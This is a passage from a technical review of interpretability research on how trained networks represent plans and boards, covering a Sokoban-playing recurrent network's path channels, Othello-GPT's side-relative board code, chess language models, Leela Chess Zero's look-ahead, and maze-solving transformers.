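| Group | Channels | Meaning of activity at a square | Success of edits |
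|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of several directions | Not reported |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent is here, and this is its next move | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | This is the agent's next move, wherever it is | 99.7% |
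| Objects | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabeled | 21 | Unclear | Not reported |

The last column gives the share of moves for which editing the channels made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen. They call the first three groups path channels.

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing the memory of other channels. The researchers reset the stored values of a group of channels to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone. This removed what the channels had accumulated over several moves but kept what they could compute quickly. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not fully explain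 the difference.

The labels are approximate. A regression on the current objects and future moves predicted the activity of box-movement channels with an average correlation of 0.66. With the current objects alone, the correlation was 0.21, so these channels mostly represent more than the current objects.

Many channels are also offset from the board by a square or two. For example, the mark for a box in column 4 might be in column 3. This may be because the network's first two layers use 4 × 4 filters, which have no central cell. The offset is the same everywhere on the board, so the code is still map-level, but anyone who edits a channel has to correct for it.

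A plan can also include two different moves through the same square, such as one box pushed right and another later pushed down. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. While the short-term "right" channel is active at the square, it suppresses the short-term "down" channel there. Once the first push is over, the suppression ends and the long-term "down" channel activates the short-term "down" channel.

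The researchers argue that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the network's behavior but only partly causes it. A probe can gain accuracy from any channel that correlates with the plan, including channels that don't affect the move. Editing along the probe's weights changes those channels too. The evidence is much stronger for the agent than for boxes. Editing agent-movement channels worked in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for edits along the probe's weights. For boxes, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

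### How the network builds and prunes a path

The first layers detect objects in the picture and mark the beginnings and ends of possible paths by activating a few squares in front of a box and a few leading up to a target. The convolutions between path channels then extend these fragments.

Let B_d(x) be the activity of the box channel for direction d at square x, and let u_d be one step in that direction. For "right", u_d is (1, 0). In simplified form, the filters pass activity along in two ways:

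Forward: B_d(x) raises B_e(x + u_d).

Backward: B_e(x) raises B_d(x − u_d).

If e is the same direction as d, the path continues straight; otherwise, it turns. For example, a box pushed right from column 3, row 3 lands on column 4, row 3. Activity in the "right" channel at the first square therefore raises activity in the "right" channel at the second and, more weakly, in the "up" and "down" channels there. Because the weights for straight lines are larger, paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

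The network's activations refer to places on the board, while its filter weights, which are the same at every square, encode one-square displacements, such as "a push to the right moves the box one column to the right". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes these filters as part of a learned transition model, although training did not require the network to predict the next state. The one-square pattern is clear in averages over many filters, but most individual filters deviate from it, often by a shift or an extra square.

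Each convolution can extend a path by only one square, so distant objects should take longer to affect the plan. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a nearby target but blocks a corridor to another box. Their network needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. The decoded plans showed the agent's route growing backward from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the first push changed when the route reached the entrance.

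Paths stop extending at walls and targets because signals from the first layers and the object channels lower the activity there. The same filters that extend a path then carry negative activity back along it and erase its last few squares.

The researchers traced this process in a 20 × 20 level where a path growing backward from a target went up, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activity spread back to the last fork, and the path then grew in the other direction. When they made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where a path was about to be erased. The edit prevented erasure in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones, which other mechanisms also suppress.

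One of those other mechanisms chooses between competing paths. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the network soon settled on one. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions' channels to zero, both routes remained active.

The outcome of this competition depends on how soon each route reaches the target, not on the route's length. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partial routes in its memory, whose full lengths were 13 and 7 squares. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they reach the target sooner as they grow.

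The reward in training included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't appear to store that penalty. The network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow, so a researcher who searched the channels for it would find nothing.

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes for a goal. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The later paper treats the strength of path activity as a rough equivalent of such a value. Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends partly on whether competition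 among path fragments counts as evaluating plans.

### From the board to the next move

To act, the network has to reduce this board-wide plan to one of four moves. The appendix of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how.

First, the network copies the boxes' paths into the agent-movement channels. To push a box, the agent must stand one square behind it, so the copy shifts by one square:

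B_d(x) raises A_d(x − u_d),

where A_d is the agent-movement channel for direction d. For example, a box that will move down from a square produces a "down" mark for the agent one square above. The agent-movement channels have extension filters of their own, which add the walk from the agent to the box.

Next, the network isolates the mark at the agent's current square. Let M(x) be 1 at the agent's square a and 0 everywhere else. The grid-next-action channels then hold approximately

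G_d(x) = M(x) · A_d(x).

The network approximates this product by adding activity at the agent's square, subtracting the plans for the other directions, and in some places subtracting the box plan from the agent plan, so that only the next move remains.

Finally, the network takes the maximum of each grid-next-action channel over the whole board and copies it to every square of the corresponding pooled-next-action channel:

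P_d = max_x G_d(x) = A_d(a).

The fully connected layer takes the pooled channels as input and outputs the move. The network learned this lookup at the agent's square during training, whereas Value Iteration Networks have it built in.

In an open example room of 5 × 5 squares, the box is at column 3, row 3, the target is at column 5, row 3, and the agent is at column 2, row 4. The agent must step down, then push the box right twice. In this idealized table, (3, 3) means column 3, row 3, and the box plan contains only pushes to the right.

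| Move | Agent's square | Box plan | Agent plan | Grid next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | (3, 3), (4, 3) | Down at (2, 4), right at (2, 3) and (3, 3) | Down at (2, 4) | Down on all squares |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (3, 3), (4, 3) | Right at (2, 3) and (3, 3) | Right at (2, 3) | Right on all squares |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | Right at (3, 3) | Right at (3, 3) | Right on all squares |

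The agent's first move leaves the box plan unchanged. The plan doesn't shift with the agent and only gets shorter as the agent carries it out. After each move, filters that detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes erase the marks for that move.

Suppose the agent starts at column 1, row 3 instead. The box plan is the same, but the agent plan has "right" at (1, 3), so the first move is "right". If the whole room shifts one column to the right, the marks in the box plan, the agent plan and the grid-next-action channels shift with it, while the pooled channels stay the same.

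The frame of reference therefore changes in two stages. A grid-next-action channel gives a direction from the agent, but the position of its activity still shows where the agent is. The maze network's "go up" channel seems to do much the same. Pooling then removes the position and keeps the direction, so the fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every square, receives the same signal for "right" wherever the agent stands.

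Edits to these two groups almost always succeeded. This confirms that the output depends on them, but channels so close to the output should have strong effects anyway. Like the maze network's late channels, they are more useful for controlling a single move than for choosing a destination. Editing the box plan is a better way to change where a box ends up.

A channel's meaning can also change within a single move. One channel in the third layer helps mark the agent's square at the first tick. By the last tick, it is the pooled channel for "left". A probe trained on one tick could therefore fail on another even though the network is the same.

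### Larger boards

If a plan consists of marks that spread by the same rule at every square, the method should also work on larger boards. The fully connected layer has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't be used there. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small readout that estimates the next action at every square and pools the results. The readout's choice matched the original layer's on 77.9 percent of moves in medium-difficulty levels.

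With this readout, the network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. Size was not the only difficulty, because it solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that were within the training limits. In simple levels with one long zigzag corridor, it solved boards up to 15 × 15 but none larger, even with extra time.

The later study found that the plan's activity fades as a path gets longer. In a simplified example where each extension keeps 80 percent of the activity, about 1 percent is left after 20 squares. If the weights are 1.2 times as large, each extension keeps 96 percent, and about 44 percent is left after 20 squares.

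The researchers multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level they had used to study how paths are erased. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. Larger weights keep long paths active but also make wrong ones harder to erase.

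This is good evidence that the path-building rule doesn't depend on particular places on the training board. But the successful large levels were specially designed, so they don't show that scaling the weights helps with large Sokoban puzzles in general.

### Other networks and another game

The researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels, three or four channels of each next-action type, and filters that extend paths forward and backward. Most also showed clear competition between directions. The automatic method missed one of the four grid-next-action channels in the original network, but the overall design does not seem to be specific to one training run.

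All five networks have the same architecture, which gives every square its own memory and preserves the board's layout throughout. This makes a map-level plan easy to learn. An architecture that reduces the resolution or stores its memory as a list might lead to a different solution.

The account of this network is also incomplete because it doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, even when the change makes no sense for solving the level. The box plan can therefore depend on the agent's position, although its marks still refer to squares of the board.

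Bush and colleagues also studied a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Single-square probes again worked well, and wider ones added little. Probe accuracy peaked around the tenth block for box routes and around the sixteenth for the agent's route, which suggests that the network computes the box routes first. Edits to the agent's route also stayed effective until later blocks than edits to box routes did.

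A network can therefore store a plan on the board without recurrence. But this ResNet also kept the full resolution in every block, so we can't tell from it what happens when a network loses the board's layout. The edits needed vectors four times as large. For both kinds of route, they worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

The last experiment tested the DRC architecture on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it. Probes found little evidence that the network represented a route for the rest of the episode. When Bush and colleagues limited the labels to the next 16 steps, single-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit, but predicting the direction as well required a 3 × 3 patch. The network might store only which squares the agent will visit, in which case the 3 × 3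 probe derives the directions from neighboring squares, or it might store the directions across several cells.

The decoded routes often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. A plan for the whole episode would be of little use because the ghosts keep moving. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they didn't edit the activations to test whether the routes affect the agent's moves.

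## Board representations in Othello and chess networks

The Sokoban network chooses its move by looking up its plan at the agent's square. Othello and chess have no such square, because each player has many pieces and can act almost anywhere on the board. But the player to move changes with every move, so the closest equivalent to an agent-centered representation in these games is the side-relative one, which labels pieces "mine" and "yours" from that player's perspective.

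### A network that predicts Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for one square where a player can place a disc (the four center squares are filled from the start). The network never receives the rules, a picture of the board or the players' colors, and the tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbors.

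Othello-GPT learned to predict moves from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training did not favor good moves over bad ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

Memorizing games cannot explain the low error rate. Black has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that did not begin with one of them, C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. Because the legal moves depend on where each player's discs are, the network probably keeps track of the board.

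The researchers looked for this record by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares in every layer, not much better than the error of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

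In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. When their linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move, the error fell to 0.4 percent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the same network with both kinds of probe. The table shows the share of squares that each probe classified correctly in the layer chosen for it.

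| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Nonlinear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | Not tested | 98.5% |

*How High Is 0.6?* also estimates how much of the board a probe could predict from where discs were placed, without working out any flips. The linear color probe did worse than this estimate, so it offers no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92 percent of what the estimate left unexplained.

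### One position over two turns

The opening of an Othello game shows how side-relative labels differ from color labels. In Li and colleagues' coordinates, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts on D5 and E4. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color.

Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5. White replies with C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4.

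| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Empty | Empty | White, "yours" |
| C5 | Empty | Black, "yours" | Black, "mine" |
| D4 | Black, "mine" | Black, "yours" | White, "yours" |
| D5 | White, "yours" | Black, "yours" | Black, "mine" |
| E4 | White, "yours" | White, "mine" | White, "yours" |
| E5 | Black, "mine" | Black, "yours" | Black, "mine" |

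The disc on E5 stays black throughout, but its label goes from "mine" to "yours" and back. The disc on D5 turns from white to black on the first move but keeps the label "yours", because its owner and the player to move change at the same time. In this encoding, a disc already on the board keeps its label after a move only if that move flips it.

The side-relative labels contain what a player needs to find a legal move. After C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. If the network confused the two sides, it would instead predict Black's options, E3, F3 and F4. With side-relative labels, both players follow the same rule, that a legal move needs a line of "yours" that ends in "mine". With color labels, the network would need two versions of the rule or a way to switch between them.

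### Why the choice of labels changed the result

Let c be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. Let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The side-relative label m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", is then

m = p · c, and therefore c = p · m.

A linear probe can convert map positions into offsets in the maze by subtraction, but the conversion in Othello is a multiplication. If the activations contain m and p separately, a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of them, and no weighted sum equals their product. Linear probes can therefore distinguish the two codes in Othello, as long as their data include both players' turns.

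The poor results with color labels fit this explanation. About 53 percent of squares in the test positions are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colors to the discs at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent of the time. The linear color probes scored between 74.5 and 79.6 percent.

A probe with a hidden layer can recover the color because

p · m = |p + m| − 1

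holds for all three values of m, and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The nonlinear board that Li and colleagues found may therefore be a linear side-relative board plus a record of whose turn it is, with the probe doing the conversion.

Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that respond to alternate moves in the list, so that at each step some heads collect information only from the current player's earlier moves and others only from the opponent's. This suggests that the network uses the distinction between the two sides while computing the board state.

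Another of their probes identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. The network is a transformer with eight layers, so it cannot compute the board by applying the flips from up to 60 moves one after another. The researchers call the flip signal unexpected and treat it as a clue to how the network computes the board.

### Editing the board inside the network

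To test whether Othello-GPT uses the decoded board, both teams changed one square in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In the example, after the move C5, changing E5 from "yours" to "mine" should remove E6 from the predicted moves and add B5 and C3.

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe gave the desired answer. Nanda and colleagues added their linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, much as Bush and colleagues later did in Sokoban. If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

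| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's color, linear side-relative probe | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, linear side-relative probe | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The predictions therefore depend on the decoded board. The result for unreachable boards is especially convincing, because the network could not have memorized moves for positions that never occur.

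Both teams changed the activations for the latest move and checked a single prediction. In an agent-centered code, the meaning of an edit left in place would change with the player to move, because adding "mine" at E5 makes the disc black on Black's turn but white on White's. Averaging over both players' turns would also largely cancel the difference between "black disc on E5" and "white disc on E5".

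### A language model trained on chess games

Researchers can use chess to test whether these results carry over to a more complex game with human players. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already tested chess language models by their responses to prompts. When the notation writes each move as a starting square and a destination square, a prompt can end with the starting square. The model's choice of destination then shows whether it has kept track of the piece on the starting square.

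In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined the internals of two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, trained to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. Like Othello-GPT, they were not rewarded for winning, but they imitated people who were trying to win. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

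Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy in the larger network, compared with 74.7 percent in an untrained one. Karvonen adopted the labels "mine" and "yours" from the Othello work, but trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same color, so the high accuracy is compatible with either a side-relative code or a color-based one. A better test would apply the probes for White's moves to Black's turns. If the code is side-relative, they should label Black's pieces "mine".

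For each position, Karvonen then chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and deleted it from the network's representation of the board by subtracting the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. The table shows how often the larger network's moves were legal.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
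| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5 to 92 percent could partly come from an edit that only discourages moving the pawn. The fall from 99.9 to 85.4 percent is more informative because edited networks sometimes moved another piece onto the deleted piece's square, which would be legal only if the square were empty. The edit therefore changed the network's representation of the board and not only how likely it was to make one move, although it also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

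The network also estimates how well the players play, which helps it predict their moves. Karvonen computed a steering vector from the difference between the network's average activations in strong and weak players' games. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding this vector raised the larger network's score against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, the score rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. The vector seems to control how strong a player the network imitates, but this doesn't show that the network represents winning as a goal.

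### Networks that receive the board

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its training rewarded winning. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to show when in training, and where in the network, it came to represent a broad range of concepts that human players use. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players don't have. The researchers checked that another network could learn these concepts, then showed example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters.

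Such concepts often describe the whole position, such as which side has more material, so they reveal little about how AlphaZero represents the location of a particular piece. The clearest evidence about locations comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, whose newer versions use transformers with one token per square.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search program it normally runs with. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Before the network receives a position, a program labels the pieces "player" and "opponent" instead of white and black, and turns the board so that the current player's side always occupies the same tokens.

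Part of the frame therefore comes with the input. A probe that finds a distinction between "mine" and "yours" in Leela shows only that the network has preserved it, whereas Othello-GPT had to compute it from a list of moves. Because the board is turned, a fixed token also refers to different squares on White's and Black's turns. The network can apply what it learns as White to Black's positions without learning the symmetry between them.

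### Future moves on their squares

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela considers future moves before choosing one. In one of their puzzles, White can win by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn captures the knight, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They expected the network to store information about that move at h4.

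"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network does not. It alters each position slightly, in a way that changes Leela's move preferences a lot and the weaker network's only a little. It then runs Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

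The most important square was the altered square in early layers, the destination of the third move in middle layers, and the destination of the first move in late layers. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same at the most influential of the other 61 squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

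One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. In the example, it would carry information from h4 to g6, where it is needed to choose the knight move. The researchers set the attention weight between the two destination squares to zero, which lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 percent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

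Other heads match the way particular pieces move. In a "knight head", for example, each square mostly exchanges information with squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. For the type of piece making the third move, they blocked the matching heads from carrying information out of that move's destination square. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

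These results resemble those from Sokoban, where activations mark places on the board and weights encode displacements between them. However, replacing a square's activations shows where the information is without showing how the network writes it. For example, the activations at h4 could mean "a rook comes here" or "a rook comes here from four squares to the left".

A probe gave further evidence that the future move itself is present. Given the destination of the first move, t₁, it scores every square y as a possible destination of the third:

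score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c,

where h_y is the list of activations at square y, c is a constant, and U and V are learned matrices that are the same for every pair of squares. The highest score picked the correct square in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network. Because U and V don't change from square to square, the probe cannot learn a separate rule for each part of the board.

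The puzzles are unusual because Leela solves all of them and each has a single best line of play. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed one line of play at a time, so it doesn't show that Leela compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that Leela can process moves up to seven ahead and consider more than one line, but that this depends strongly on the position.

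A second follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that Leela "forgets", where the right move is the top choice in a middle layer but not in the output. It concluded that learned preferences for certain kinds of moves can override the result of looking ahead. So even when a winning line can be read from the middle layers, the network may not play it.

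### Is a decodable board a world model?

Many researchers describe Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as a world model. Others object that a network can contain a decodable board representation without representing the game coherently. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a board representation alone would not count as a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition.

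*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why legal predictions are weak evidence that a network represents the board. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random almost always makes a legal move, although it has no record of the board. The paper proposed two stricter tests.

The compression test uses different move sequences that lead to the same position. In chess, for example, White can play e4 and Nf3 in either order, with Black playing e5 in between. A network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both sequences. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network identifies continuations that are legal in only one of them.

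Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games between people. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and checked whether the network could still finish the game legally.

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
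| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

The objection therefore applies to the championship network, not to the one in which Nanda and colleagues found the side-relative code. It is still a serious reason for caution about probes, because nonlinear probes on the championship network classified up to 90.6 percent of squares correctly even though the network treated almost every pair of equivalent openings differently.

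The score of zero may exaggerate the problem. A pair of openings fails if, in even one sampled continuation, the network gives a move at least a 1 percent probability after one opening but not after the other. A network that imitates experts gives many legal but poor moves probabilities near that threshold. But the championship network also fails the test with replaced moves, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The cause could be that championship games are strategic, or that there were far fewer of them, about 140,000 compared with 20 million random games.

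A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether knowledge of the board helps a network learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a small number of examples. A network that generalizes by board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently.

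A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 at treating identical boards alike, about the same as one that started from random weights (0.71). It scored lower at telling different boards apart (0.62 compared with 0.84), and it tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. The researchers conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

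This method doesn't depend on whether a network labels discs by color or by side, because it tests only whether two boards are the same. The researchers' other tasks do depend on it. To decide whether Black or White has more discs, for example, a network with a perfect side-relative board would have to learn to reverse its answer every turn. The experiments also measure what a network learns during further training, whereas the edits by Nanda and colleagues test more directly what Othello-GPT uses to predict moves.

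### Rules, heuristics and turns

Another objection is that Othello-GPT computes the board using many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. A 2024 LessWrong post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that it had learned such a "bag of heuristics". In the opening example, one rule might be "if the latest move was C5 and E5 is not empty, mark D5 as 'yours'". This rule would usually be right but fail in some positions.

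*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extended this work by describing the combinations of board conditions that activate individual neurons. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the neurons for trapping an opponent's discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes predicts all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first read the whole board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in this phase, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both its board representation and some shortcuts.

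A network can represent the board while relying on narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the network as first updating its board representation and then using it to find legal moves, and a large set of narrow rules could carry out both steps. An accurate board representation therefore need not come from a compact version of Othello's rules. A network that relies on narrow rules may fail in positions those rules don't cover.

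*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defends the world-model interpretation. The study trained models from seven language-model families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. It argues that the results give more direct evidence than earlier probes did that these models learn the board.

The evidence is less favorable for chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess and had programs play legal moves against them to provoke illegal replies. None of the networks reliably replied with legal moves. The table shows how often four of these programs succeeded against a network trained to predict moves on 10 million random games.

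| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| Make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| Make a board probe as wrong as possible | 54.1% |
| Play the network's own preferred legal move | 17.2% |

Misleading the board probe was less effective than playing at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves. However, their probes read the last layer, which may be too late to find a causal role. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer chess network, moves were legal on the altered board 85.5 percent of the time for layer 5 but only 42.5 percent for layer 8, hardly more than the 41 percent without an edit. A network could use its board representation in the middle layers and still have a decodable board in the last layer that no longer affects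 its moves.

For Othello, Cao and colleagues studied three kinds of illegal moves: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal for the other player. The last kind is directly relevant to the side-relative code, because swapping "mine" and "yours" would produce exactly these moves. Othello-GPT gave illegal moves little probability throughout the game, although this rose to about 7 percent by move 58. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three illegal kinds.

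The researchers leave causal tests to future work. One such test would swap "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square at once. After the move C5, the network's predictions should then change from C4, C6 and E6 to E3, F3 and F4.

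## Transformers and language models that move through mazes

Othello and chess networks track many pieces, but a transformer can also move a single agent through a maze. Its architecture doesn't favor a map the way a convolutional network's does, because it takes a list of tokens as input and has to learn which ones describe neighboring squares. Whether its representation is agent-centered or map-level depends largely on how researchers convert the maze into tokens and what they train the network to predict.

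### Mazes written as lists of passages

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each square has its own token, such as "(2,3)". The prompt lists the pairs of squares connected by an open passage, in random order with a semicolon after each pair, and then names the start and the target. The network continues the text with the squares on the shortest path.

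This format is map-level in both its input and its output. The prompt identifies squares by name, and the network outputs the name of the next square instead of "right" or "up". Unlike the Procgen mouse, which has to turn the cheese's location into a direction, these transformers never have to make that conversion.

The order of the prompt also limits where the transformers can form agent-centered representations. The prompt lists the maze's passages before it gives the start position, and the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at the list of passages therefore cannot depend on the start position, so any information they hold about the maze has to be map-level.

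At the token that opens the path, the network has already read the start, so it could use either an agent-centered or a map-level code. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on this one token to detect whether each side of every square has a wall. In their best network, which has 9.6 million parameters, the probes were most accurate at layer 2, at more than 90 percent. Some of this accuracy comes from the maze's outer walls, which are always present.

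A linear probe for walls is better evidence of a map than a linear probe for coordinates. Subtraction converts one position into an offset, but it cannot convert a whole layout of walls. Let m(a) be 1 at the start's square and 0 elsewhere, and let r(d) be 1 if there is a wall at offset d from the start. The wall at square x is then

w(x) = Σ_a m(a) · r(x − a).

Each term is a product, which a linear probe cannot compute. If the network had stored only the start and each wall's offset from it, the probes should have done poorly on mazes with different starts.

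The probes don't show that the network uses this map. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found only that the maze became easier to decode during the periods of training when performance improved most. In a wider set of networks, some solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the best ones had one. A smaller network, trained on mazes without forks, also had no clear linear map, but it had an attention head that mostly retrieved information from squares one step from the current one along an open passage. The tokens are names of places, but the head selects them relative to the current position.

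In new 6 × 6 mazes with forks, the best network reached the target 99.2 percent of the time but avoided crossing walls only 84 percent of the time. In at least 15 percent of mazes, it reached the target by crossing walls, so it used information about the target more reliably than information about the walls.

### Adding and removing passages

A year later, several of the same researchers tested whether stored passages affect the path. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers with about 19 million parameters each. One has a learned vector for each position in the text, and the other has a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens in the text. Neither encoding describes positions in the maze. The first network solved 96.6 percent of mazes and the second 94.3 percent.

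In the first layer of both networks, some attention heads copy the names of two connected squares to the semicolon that follows them. To find out how the network stores the connection there, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set that it learns without labels.

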